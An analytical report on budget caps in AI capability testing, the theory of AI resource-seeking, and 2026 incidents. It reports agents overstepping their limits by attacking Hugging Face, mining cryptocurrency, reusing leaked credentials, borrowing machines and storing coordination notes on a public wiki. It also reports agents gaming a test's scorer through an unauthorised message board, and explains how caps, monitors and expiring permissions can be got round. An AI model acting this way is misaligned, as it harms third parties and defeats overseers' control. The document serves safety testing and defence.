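A cap in dollars also becomes less strict as prices fall. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, $100 will buy a year from now what $1,300 buys today, so a tester would have to lower a $100 cap to about $7.70 to keep it equally strict.

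This matters for a tester who sets a cap well below the cost of some dangerous result. If the result costs m times the cap and prices fall by a factor of f each year, the margin disappears after

log m / log f

years. Suppose a break-in costs $1,000 and the cap is $100, so m is 10. The table shows how long the margin lasts at several of Epoch AI's estimated rates.

| Yearly fall in cost | Today's price of what $100 buys in a year | Time until $100 pays for the break-in |
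|---|---:|---:|
| 4.7-fold (two years after models first reach a score) | $470 | 18 months |
| 7-fold (slowest estimate for games) | $700 | 14 months |
| 13-fold (average) | $1,300 | 11 months |
| 19-fold (fastest estimate for mathematics) | $1,900 | 9 months |
| 75-fold (when models have just reached a score) | $7,500 | 6 months |

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium at first, before competition and better technology bring the price down. This is awkward for safety testers, because the cost of a dangerous ability may fall fastest when the ability has only just appeared.

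But the 13-fold figure is an average over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It does not include break-ins or other long agent tasks, for which costs may fall at a different rate. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

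The estimate also tracks the price of the cheapest model that can reach the score, so a tester who keeps using the same model at the same price gets no more for $100 than before. If no model can yet do a task at any price, there is no starting cost to project from. A tester who relies on a dollar cap should therefore measure the cost again for each new model instead of dividing last year's figure by 13.

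A token cap is unaffected by prices, but it also becomes outdated as systems achieve more with the same number of tokens. On AISI's corporate range, performance at a fixed budget improved nearly sixfold.

### Testing at several budgets

The most direct remedy is to publish the whole curve instead of a single score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this, along with comparing models over the same range of budgets and stating how many answers each model could submit. The low end of the curve also shows what someone with little money could achieve.

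A long run whose budget is hidden from the system also shows the result at every smaller budget, so a tester doesn't need separate runs for each one. A short run can't show the result at a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* describes a model that seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but its runs had a low cap, so they gave little evidence of what it would do with more.

Large budgets are expensive, although estimates differ widely. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that a single 100-million-token run costs $3,000 to $5,000, assuming a price of $30 or $50 per million for every token. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The difference is probably partly because many runs end early and providers charge less for text the model rereads.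 At $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model, which a government institute can afford but some university groups cannot.

To choose a budget, Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts and each uses its full budget:

- At $5 per attempt, two succeed, so each success costs $250.
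- At $20, 20 succeed, at $100 each.
- At $60, 22 succeed, at about $273 each.

The $20 budget is the most economical, and it suits a company that wants to know what the agent would cost in use. In a test for dangerous abilities, it would miss the last two successes. AISI is working on a different standard, a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking that more tokens no longer let the model solve new tasks. That is a better basis for saying a model lacks an ability, though the model could still succeed with a budget larger than any tested.

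### Predicting from cheaper runs

Testers could avoid some of this expense by extrapolating from results at small budgets. Success rates on AISI's hacking tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, as does progress on its cyber ranges. If a model scored 20% at 1 million tokens and 30% at 10 million, extending the trend would predict 40% at 100 million.

Scores can't keep rising with the budget forever, because none can exceed 100%, and they may level off much sooner. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reports that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it covered. Extending the trend from capped runs would then overestimate ability. It can also underestimate ability, when a model is stuck for most of a run and then finds the step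 that makes the rest possible.

Research on individual runs gives little reason for confidence in predicting a run's later results from its early ones. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), forecasters including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw the first 5–20% of an AI research agent's run and predicted how its best score would develop. None did better than assuming the score would not change. When the forecasters saw several runs of the same task together, they could judge which tasks had the most room for improvement. Testers could use such forecasts to decide which tasks should get a large budget, but they would still need to run those tasks with it.

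Rare successes are especially hard to predict from a few attempts. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. Twenty attempts will all fail about 82% of the time, but a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a success. From 20 failures alone, a tester can't distinguish this agent from one that could never succeed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) finds that standard methods for this kind of prediction have statistical flaws, which matter most when data is limited. It suggests making more attempts on the harder problems.

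Other methods save money by stopping runs whose outcome already seems clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses programs trained on other agents' runs to predict at each step whether a run will succeed. On a benchmark of software repairs, it stopped about 35% of runs early with 95% accuracy and changed the agents' scores by an average of 1.1 points. That is good enough for tracking ordinary progress, but if the accuracy applies to the stopped runs, about 1 in 20 of those predictions would be wrong, and some of the errors could be the unexpected successes a safety test is meant to find.

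### Capping effects instead of reasoning

Testers can also leave the agent's reasoning uncapped and limit only what the agent can do to the outside world. In the weighted cap described earlier, tokens would have a weight of zero, while messages to strangers, purchases and connections to outside computers would have high weights or be blocked. The agent could then use its full ability without the tester accepting more outside harm.

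AISI used an extreme version in September 2026 to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets it had no permission to attack. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the entire environment, including the results of GPT-6 Astra's actions. GPT-6 Astra could attempt an attack in full, but none of its actions reached a real system.

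For a test of ability, isolating the agent without capping its reasoning is usually the better choice, because it limits the harm directly and leaves the measurement largely intact. But a simulated company may respond differently from a real one, and a test without internet access can understate what an agent could do with it. Unlimited reasoning also gives the agent more time to find a gap in the isolation, so the isolation has to be stronger than in a short test.

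Reasoning also can't be fully separated from effects. If a model works out how to make a dangerous weapon, its written answer is itself an effect once somebody reads it. A tester can restrict who sees the answers, but someone or something has to read them to find out what they contain. Reasoning also costs money, so a tester still needs a spending cap, set high enough that few runs reach it, and should report how many did.

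### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for adequate budgets in principle but doesn't set a number. In its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, providers of the most advanced models commit to testing methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model. The code lists adapting test-time compute as one such method.

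Two of its requirements affect how large a cap should be. Testers must be at least as able as relevant "misuse actors" to get results from the model, and they must match the way customers are likely to use it. A $100 cap would be hard to defend under either requirement if criminals or customers could spend $10,000. Attackers in the METR theft used $600,000 in credits, so the appropriate cap for some threats may be very large.

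The code also requires "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It suggests at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse most tests. Between full assessments, providers can use lighter tests that need not meet these standards, so a low score in one is weaker evidence that a model is safe. One possible trigger for a lighter test is a change in the computing available while a model works.

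Following the code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against them since August 2, 2026. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' published practices with the code and recorded measures that included flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts.

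Any figure in dollars or tokens would soon be out of date, but leaving out a number lets two companies reach different conclusions about similar models. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could move it across a threshold for dangerous ability. If companies had to publish the curve of success rate against budget, the largest budget they tested and the share of runs that reached it, a regulator could see whether a low score came from the model or from the cap.

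## Whether agents acquire resources of their own

A resource cap limits what an agent can do only while the agent has no resources beyond those its testers gave it. Long before language models could operate computers, some researchers argued that capable agents would try to acquire more. Most of the evidence from real agents dates from 2026.

### Why almost any goal might call for more resources

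In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives" "unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. Philosophers later used the term instrumental convergence for the wider idea that very different goals call for the same means.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro argues that space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. More computing, for instance, lets the robot examine more moves. Its goal gives no weight to the people who own the computers, so Omohundro expects it to steal resources and copy itself onto other machines.

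*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, lists trade as well as theft among the ways to gain resources. Like the 2007 paper, it also describes a drive to use existing resources more efficiently. An agent near the end of its token budget could therefore look for more tokens or waste fewer, and the argument alone isn't enough to predict which it would do.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a program's goals have no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. A chess program chooses only among legal moves, so extra computing power will never lead it to rent a server. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but an agent that can type commands has a much wider range of actions, which may include renting a server if its sandbox has a route to the internet.

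### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

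They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

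Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The main theorem covers choices in which one action leaves more options open than another. Suppose going left leads to a single final state, shutdown, while going right lets the agent choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should go right in three-quarters of cases. The general proof also relies on swapping rewards between states, and it requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller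 one.

A bigger budget has roughly this structure, since an agent with $100 can do everything it could do with $20 and more. But the theorem gives equal weight to all reward functions, including many that no company would use for training. It also assumes an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues leave real, learned policies to future work and make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the mathematics to policies that are slightly less than optimal, but not to agents that overlook most of their options.

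### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues against the usual inference that agents will seek resources because resources are useful for most goals. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and will probably fail. An AI told to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard computers first, since that would delay the milk.

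To test the idea, Gallow supposes that an ideally rational agent has desires sampled at random from all possible ones. For any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example, the chances of choosing each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%, instead of a third each. Gallow also finds that the agent is biased towards preserving its desires and towards having more choices later, but not towards acquiring resources as such.

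Gallow's results differ from those of Turner and colleagues partly because Gallow's agent may care about which actions it takes as well as the final state. In the left-or-right example, only the final state matters. An agent that enjoys calculating digits of π may prefer not to stop and collect more computers, even if they would speed up the work later. Extra resources and extra choices often go together, but not always, since an agent that steals a server may lose all its other options if it is caught.

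*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments for instrumental convergence depend on what it means to "promote" a goal. It concludes that neither of two existing accounts of promotion supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

None of this work predicts how often a trained model will look for extra resources. Training rewards particular results, such as passing a test. It doesn't produce an optimal agent or pick desires at random. Gallow accepts that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument.

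For an agent that aims only to pass its test, the costs and benefits are easier to compare. Suppose it would pass with probability S using its own budget, and with probability S′ if it had some extra resource. An attempt to get that resource works with probability q and costs c, measured as a loss in the chance of passing, because the attempt uses up tokens or may lead someone to stop the run. The attempt is worthwhile if

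q × (S′ − S) > c

Let q be 30% and c be 5 percentage points. On an easy task, the resource might raise the chance of passing from 95% to 100%. The expected gain is 1.5 points, which is less than c, so the attempt isn't worthwhile. On a task that the agent cannot do without a copy of the answer, the expected gain is 30 points, which is well above c. Such an agent should therefore seek outside resources only when the task is hard enough to justify the attempt. A real model may behave differently, because training can also teach it to respect limits, or to ignore them out of habit.

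### Whether agents are able to do it

The chance that an agent acquires a resource in a given run is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that its attempt succeeds. Tests that order the agent to try measure only its ability. If an agent tries in one run in 1,000 and half of its attempts succeed, 10,000 runs will produce about five acquisitions, however well it scores on such a test.

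The best-known early test was RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, covered the abilities an agent would need to replicate itself. Obtaining resources was one of its four areas. The others were copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a secured system, installing them on new computers, and keeping the copies running.

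The five models the institute tested could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled with the identity checks that many services require. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication.

Those scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. That is a sensible standard for a safety test, because an agent that copies itself may need to succeed only once, but it makes the models look more reliable than they were. A model with a 6.7% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 50% chance of solving the task at least once in ten.

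*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tests a similar ability more directly. In its default exercise, a main agent gives a helper the name and login of a second machine. The helper has to set up the same model there and check that it answers requests. The copy then writes text on the second machine, where a meter on the original agent's tokens won't count it. The helper is told that it has unrestricted permissions and should act without asking questions, so a success shows that a model can copy itself when instructed to but doesn't show that it is inclined to.

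Agents' ability to gain access to other computers has grown fastest. In the institute's tests on the Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened company network in all 12 runs, although it had a head start and faced no defenders. The evidence that agents can earn money honestly is weaker. The shopkeeper in Project Vend lost money at first. Both it and the agent that overspent on DN42 started with money or a key that a person had given them.

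### The cryptocurrency-mining case

*Let It Flow* (2025), from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the development of an agent called ROME. A firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns digital money by doing calculations.

The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the alert times with its own records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code. It also found from the logs that the agent had started the actions itself and had opened a connection to an outside computer. The agent had not been asked to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

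The team had provided its GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models, for training. An agent that used them to mine cryptocurrency was taking computing power that nobody had allotted to it. A token cap would hardly have limited the mining, because one short command can start a program that runs for days. Even a meter on total GPU use might not have revealed it, since the mining took capacity that training would otherwise have used.

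The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, but doesn't include the logs, the amount mined or the agent's reasons. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes attempted mining, whereas the paper reports that the agent actually diverted GPU capacity.

*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that the agent had decided money would help with its task. Commenters replied that the paper gives no such motive. One also noticed that the paper describes the incident in a part about preparing training data. The agent may have been one of the models that produced examples for ROME rather than ROME itself.

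Another commenter quoted a follow-up statement, attributed to Alibaba, saying that a model had been assigned to find out why a server's processor was unusually busy. The model "decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner" to create a suspicious process, according to the statement, and did so entirely inside an isolated sandbox. If that is accurate, the model was doing an audit badly and wasn't after money.

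But the statement is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes repeated violations outside the intended sandbox and a connection to an outside address. Outsiders can't tell which account is right unless the team publishes its logs. The case is reasonable evidence that an agent may misuse computing resources without being asked to, but weak evidence that this agent was trying to build up resources for later.

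### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents under evaluation gained internet access, credentials and outside computing resources, and shared findings across separate runs. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Neither organisation took payment, though their agreement with OpenAI limited what they could investigate.

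*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

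The agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. This fits the basic idea of instrumental convergence fairly well, because the agents sought access as a means to a good score.

The agents' behavior fits less well with Omohundro's claim that agents will protect themselves. Some ended their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared mainly about its own survival, or even its own score, would have had little reason to do so.

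The 1,200 agents did not act independently, so the total is weak evidence of how many would have started cheating alone. One agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and posted the first message on July 8, and more than 50 others had posted within a few hours. OpenAI also concluded that messages from other agents had drawn models away from their assigned goals.

Training had probably made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards in training after getting around the limits of their environment, and that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs behind the research model. An agent trained this way may repeat what earned rewards before, without having to work out that resources are useful.

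The setting also matters because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, cut their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents, fewer than seven would still have joined.

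Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool flagged related activity on June 27. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, so the alert worked only as a soft cap. Models from other companies also reached real systems during tests that summer, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI's training.

### Separate caps, shared work

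When agents pool resources, a cap on each run also may not limit the total tokens used on a task. According to Greenblatt, the agent that started the message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. No tokens moved between them, so neither agent's meter would have shown a transfer.

Such a pair could finish a task too large for either budget alone, as could agents that attack the same cyber range in turn. The pair would not need a shared target, because a short note can contain the result of a lot of work. If one agent uses 9 million tokens on the first part of a task and writes down what it learned in 1,000, the other can read the note and continue from there.

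The agents' combined budget is still a valid limit on the tokens they can use, but for 1,200 agents with 10 million tokens each, it would be 12 billion. Restoring a range between runs removes most of what one agent leaves for the next, but here the agents' findings were on a message board that their testers never meant to exist.

### Difficult tasks and long runs

OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and as they used more reasoning tokens. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

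If the agents discussed 100 different tasks, 93 were among the 198 unsolved tasks (47% of that group) and seven were among the 700 that some model had solved (1%). An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed, and this ratio is the same whatever the number of tasks discussed.

The cost-benefit condition predicts this. An agent that can solve its task gains little from outside help, while one with an impossible task has no other way to pass. A simpler explanation is that agents with solvable tasks finished and stopped before they had any reason to look for outside help. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, most of the trouble arose in the unsolved tasks.

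ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, but others among the 198 unsolved ones may only have been too hard for the models so far. OpenAI had also unintentionally set impossible tasks in training. In May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It worked on the problem for a long time and then tried to get that access.

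The link with tokens is harder to interpret. OpenAI compared agents at different levels of reasoning effort, some far above what its customers can use. If each level had a similar mix of tasks, the link can't be explained just by hard tasks using more tokens. But a longer run also gives an agent more time to come across messages that others have left, so some of the effect may come from the message board and would disappear in a test without one.

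### Smaller budgets or better tasks

The case for smaller budgets depends on when in a run the behaviour starts. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of starting it during each million tokens. The chance that it starts is then 9.6% in a run of 10 million tokens and 1% in a run of 1 million. But if the tester replaces the long run with ten short ones, the chance that it starts in at least one of them is again 9.6%, so the smaller cap doesn't reduce the total risk.

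If the chance is instead zero for the first 5 million tokens and 2% for each million after that, the long run still has a 9.6% chance of trouble, but the ten short runs have none. Smaller budgets therefore help most if agents turn to forbidden methods only after ordinary ones have failed. OpenAI reports that agents rarely gave up and often moved to more out-of-bounds methods over time, which suggests this pattern. Pooling weakens the benefit, because a new agent that reads its predecessors' notes can start where they stopped.

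A smaller budget also hides ability. On AISI's short hacking tasks, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens, so a cap low enough to keep agents from seeking other ways to pass might also prevent some legitimate late successes. This drawback is smaller for tasks on which extra tokens have never helped. No budget had produced a correct answer to any of the 198 unsolved tasks, and the longest runs on them mostly gave agents more time to look for another way to pass.

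Better tasks would address the problem closer to its source. Before a test, testers can confirm that a reference solution works in the agent's sandbox, with the same files and permissions. This check would probably have caught the problem with the May spreadsheet task. Testers can also let an agent report that a task is impossible and give it credit if it is right. In the cost-benefit condition, this raises what the agent can earn honestly, so it has less to gain from trying to get outside resources.

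This also has limits. A test for dangerous abilities needs some tasks that current models can't do, or it won't show when a new model can. A task to find an unknown flaw in real software may have no reference solution to check. Credit for giving up could also teach agents to abandon hard tasks too soon, which would make them look less capable than they are. Agents trained to probe their surroundings may also do so on solvable tasks, as 7% of the tasks on the message board suggest.

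On balance, the July evidence supports fixing the tasks before shrinking every budget. Solved and unsolved tasks differ greatly, while the separate effect of tokens is uncertain, and a low cap on all tasks would lose useful results. A tester could start every task with a modest budget and extend it only where more tokens seem likely to help.

The tasks still unfinished at the first cap will include nearly all the impossible ones, so an automatic extension would give the largest budgets to the agents with the strongest reason to cheat. Before extending a run, someone should check that the task has a solution and review what the agent has been trying.

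## When a cap still holds for an agent that can acquire resources

The amount an agent can use in a test is its starting budget plus whatever it takes in:

A(t) = B + I(t)

The total available to an agent by time t is A(t) = B + I(t), where B is its budget and I(t) is everything that has come in from outside by then. In a closed test, I(t) is zero, so capping B caps the total. In an open test, capping only B does not limit the total.

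Suppose an agent has $100 and rents a server for $5 an hour, which it can do for 20 hours. If it also earns $4 an hour, its balance falls by only $1 an hour, so it lasts 100 hours and spends $500. If it earns $5 an hour, the money never runs out. An agent that spends s dollars an hour and earns y lasts

T = B / (s − y)

hours, provided that y is less than s.

| Income per hour | Hours until the money runs out | Total spent |
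|---|---:|---:|
| $0 | 20 | $100 |
| $2 | 33 | $167 |
| $4 | 100 | $500 |
| $4.90 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| $5 or more | Never | No limit |

Close to the break-even point, a small rise in income affects total spending far more than the size of the budget does. Raising income from $4 to $4.90 an hour multiplies total spending by ten, while halving the budget only halves it. At the break-even income of $5 an hour, the starting budget matters only because it has to last until the first income arrives.

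This calculation leaves out free computing. If the agent rents the server for two hours and then moves its work to a free machine, the meter stays at $10 however long the agent keeps running. Someone who looks only at the meter can't tell this agent from one that finished early.

### What a spending meter can see

Outside resources can reach an agent in several ways, and most of them leave no trace in its own account.

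| Inflow | Example | What a meter on the agent's account shows |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A customer pays for work | The income, if it goes to that account |
| Gifts | Someone sends money or lends a server | The money, but not the server |
| Free services | A free account or a public website | Nothing |
| Borrowed accounts | A colleague's login | Nothing, since any charge goes to the owner |
| Theft | A stolen key or a hijacked server | Nothing, since the victim gets the bill |
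| Labour | A person or another agent does part of the work | Wages, if the agent pays any |

Agents have occasionally looked for money during tests. Android Authority, a technology news site, reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money to pay for a phone number during one of the tests that Anthropic disclosed in July. A meter would have shown any money that reached an account the testers knew about.

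The other cases from 2026 mostly involve things that cost the agent nothing. OpenAI (2026) describes a cyber-range test that AISI began on July 25, with live internet access so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI found 19 events that went beyond the scope of the test, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. That model registered accounts with outside network services, which are often free, and reused a login code that another company's agent had left in public view. AISI noticed the activity on July 28 because of unusual data transfers, and a spending meter would probably not have revealed it.

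Agents have also used a public German wiki to store information and coordinate, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. When the site's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would be deleted later. The wiki gave the agents free storage and let each agent that read it benefit from the others' work. METR (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in the July incident.

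Borrowing can happen inside a company too. OpenAI reports that when a model in internal use lacked a resource it needed, it logged in to other machines belonging to the same owner. It also tried and failed to reach some that belonged to colleagues. Such borrowing might not change the company's total computing bill, because the company was already paying for the machines.

Sometimes a forbidden action even lowers an agent's metered spending. In one group of cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code. An agent that bypasses a $50 fee gains something worth $50, but its meter shows $50 less than if it had paid.

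### Counting every inflow

If testers can count everything an agent takes in, they can subtract it from the budget. An agent with a $100 budget that receives a $30 gift could then spend only $70 from the budget, so its total resources would stay at $100.

Testers can track an agent's money with ordinary bookkeeping, but for every other resource they have to monitor the agent's logins, network traffic and use of machines, and then put a price on what they find. This monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. At that rate, monitoring $10,000 worth of model use costs about $2,000.

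The method fails when testers notice too late that the agent has gained resources. In the AISI test, the institute learned about the outside accounts only after three days, though it then contained the activity within about an hour. Estimates of how much a resource should count against the cap are also unreliable, because a free account or a short note from another agent may save any amount of work.

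A rough comparison of an agent's metered spending with its usual rate can still reveal a problem. If an agent normally costs $5 an hour and has been working for ten hours, its meter should read about $50. A reading of $10 suggests that it got about $40 worth of computing elsewhere. But an agent that keeps its paid server and adds a free one will pass this check.

### Credits with no value outside the test

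Testers can also pay an agent in credits that only the test's own shops accept. The agent can practise buying and selling, but it can't use its budget to rent a real server or hire a person.

Someone has to build those shops, and an imitation merchant may not behave like a real one. Project Vend was informative largely because real customers kept persuading the shopkeeper to give discounts, which simulated customers in a closed economy might not have done.

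Credits that seem worthless outside a test can still have value there if they buy real model calls. Such calls are useful to outsiders, as the theft from METR showed, so an agent could offer to run their requests in exchange for something else.

Giving an agent worthless credits also doesn't stop it from acquiring real resources. An agent with 1,000 play dollars can spend real money if it finds a working card number online.

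### A cap on total use

A tester can cap what the agent uses regardless of who paid for it. In the server example, the wallet would block further payments once the agent had spent $100 in total. The agent that earns $4 an hour would stop after 20 hours with $80 left over, and earning $5 or $50 an hour would not let it run longer.

An agent that is supposed to run a business is difficult to test under a cap that stops it from spending what it earns. Under such a cap, the shopkeeper in Project Vend could have spent its original $1,000 on stock but could not have reinvested its sales income, even if every sale had made a profit.

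A cap limits only the resources that its meter counts. In July, one agent took over an application belonging to another company's cloud customer, and a limit on OpenAI's own servers would not have counted that computing. Similarly, a fuel limit does not count the energy a glider can gain from rising air, and a robot's energy limit does not count the energy in gas the robot can release by opening a valve.

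A cap on model calls has an advantage over a cap on money here. If the agent's model runs only on the provider's servers, every new decision needs a call that the provider can count, even if the agent acts through a hundred borrowed machines. The agent can get around this cap by copying the model, switching to a different model that someone else pays for, or sharing the work with other agents. It can also start a program that runs without further decisions, such as one that mines cryptocurrency.

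### Permission that expires

Testers can give an agent permission to run for a short period, after which it must request renewal. A program outside the agent's control renews the permission if its checks find nothing wrong and refuses if they find a problem. Even an agent that has earned a million dollars can't continue without renewal.

If the agent spends r dollars an hour and each permission lasts L hours, it can spend at most r × L after its last renewal. For an agent that spends $5 an hour with ten-minute permissions, that is about 83 cents. Long permissions offer much less protection. The agent that overspent on DN42, for example, had a key that lasted a week.

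Control Room, OpenAI's central system for stopping research jobs, works in a similar way. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, explains that the next time a job requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all such requests are refused until it works again. But a job's permission does not seem to expire by itself, so a job with an undetected problem could keep running until a person or a monitoring program orders it to stop.

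A slower version involves people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

The main drawback is interruption. If a fault in the checking system stops every job, hundreds of harmless runs may lose time. Testers can make permissions last longer to reduce this, but then a runaway agent can also run for longer.

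Expiry can fail because the mechanism breaks or because reviewers approve too much. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Reviewers who have to renew hundreds of permissions a day could easily make the same mistake.

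Software also has to enforce the permission, not just display it as a message for the agent to read. One agent in the July incident had doubts about attacking a real system but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A copy of an agent running on someone else's computer would not need the tester's permission.

### Closing the test

Physically closing the test keeps I at zero, so the starting budget is all the agent will ever have.

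This is the strongest of these conditions, but it limits what testers can study. They have to supply every file and program the agent legitimately needs, and they can't observe how it behaves on live websites. AISI left internet access on in its July test because a real attacker would have it. Complete physical separation also requires running the model on computers inside the test, which outside testers usually can't do because the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

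Most closed tests therefore depend on software settings, which people can get wrong. Irregular ran hacking exercises that it intended to isolate, and told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access. According to OpenAI, a setup error had left the connection open. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

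Anthropic had similar trouble with tests at Irregular. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to allow only a connection to the model itself. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, and to tell the agent "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that it has no access. An agent that reaches the internet after being told it has no access has reason to think that what it finds there is simulated. An instruction still applies when the isolation fails, although the agent may ignore it.

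### What suppliers can check

An agent that needs more computing power usually has to get it from a company, which can check who is asking. Identity checks were already an obstacle for models in the institute's 2025 tests of self-replication. Many online services also ask for a phone number before they open an account, which may be why Claude Mythos 5 sought one.

Suppliers can also enforce processor quotas and restrictions on payment tokens. These checks work best if the tester arranges them in advance, for example by giving the agent a separate account with a low quota. Otherwise, the supplier knows what its customer may buy but not what the tester meant the agent to have.

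A stolen key passes most of these checks because the supplier sees a valid request from an existing customer. The supplier can look for unusual activity instead, but the results have been mixed. Hugging Face publicly reported the July intrusion four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents, but nobody noticed the theft of METR's key for weeks.

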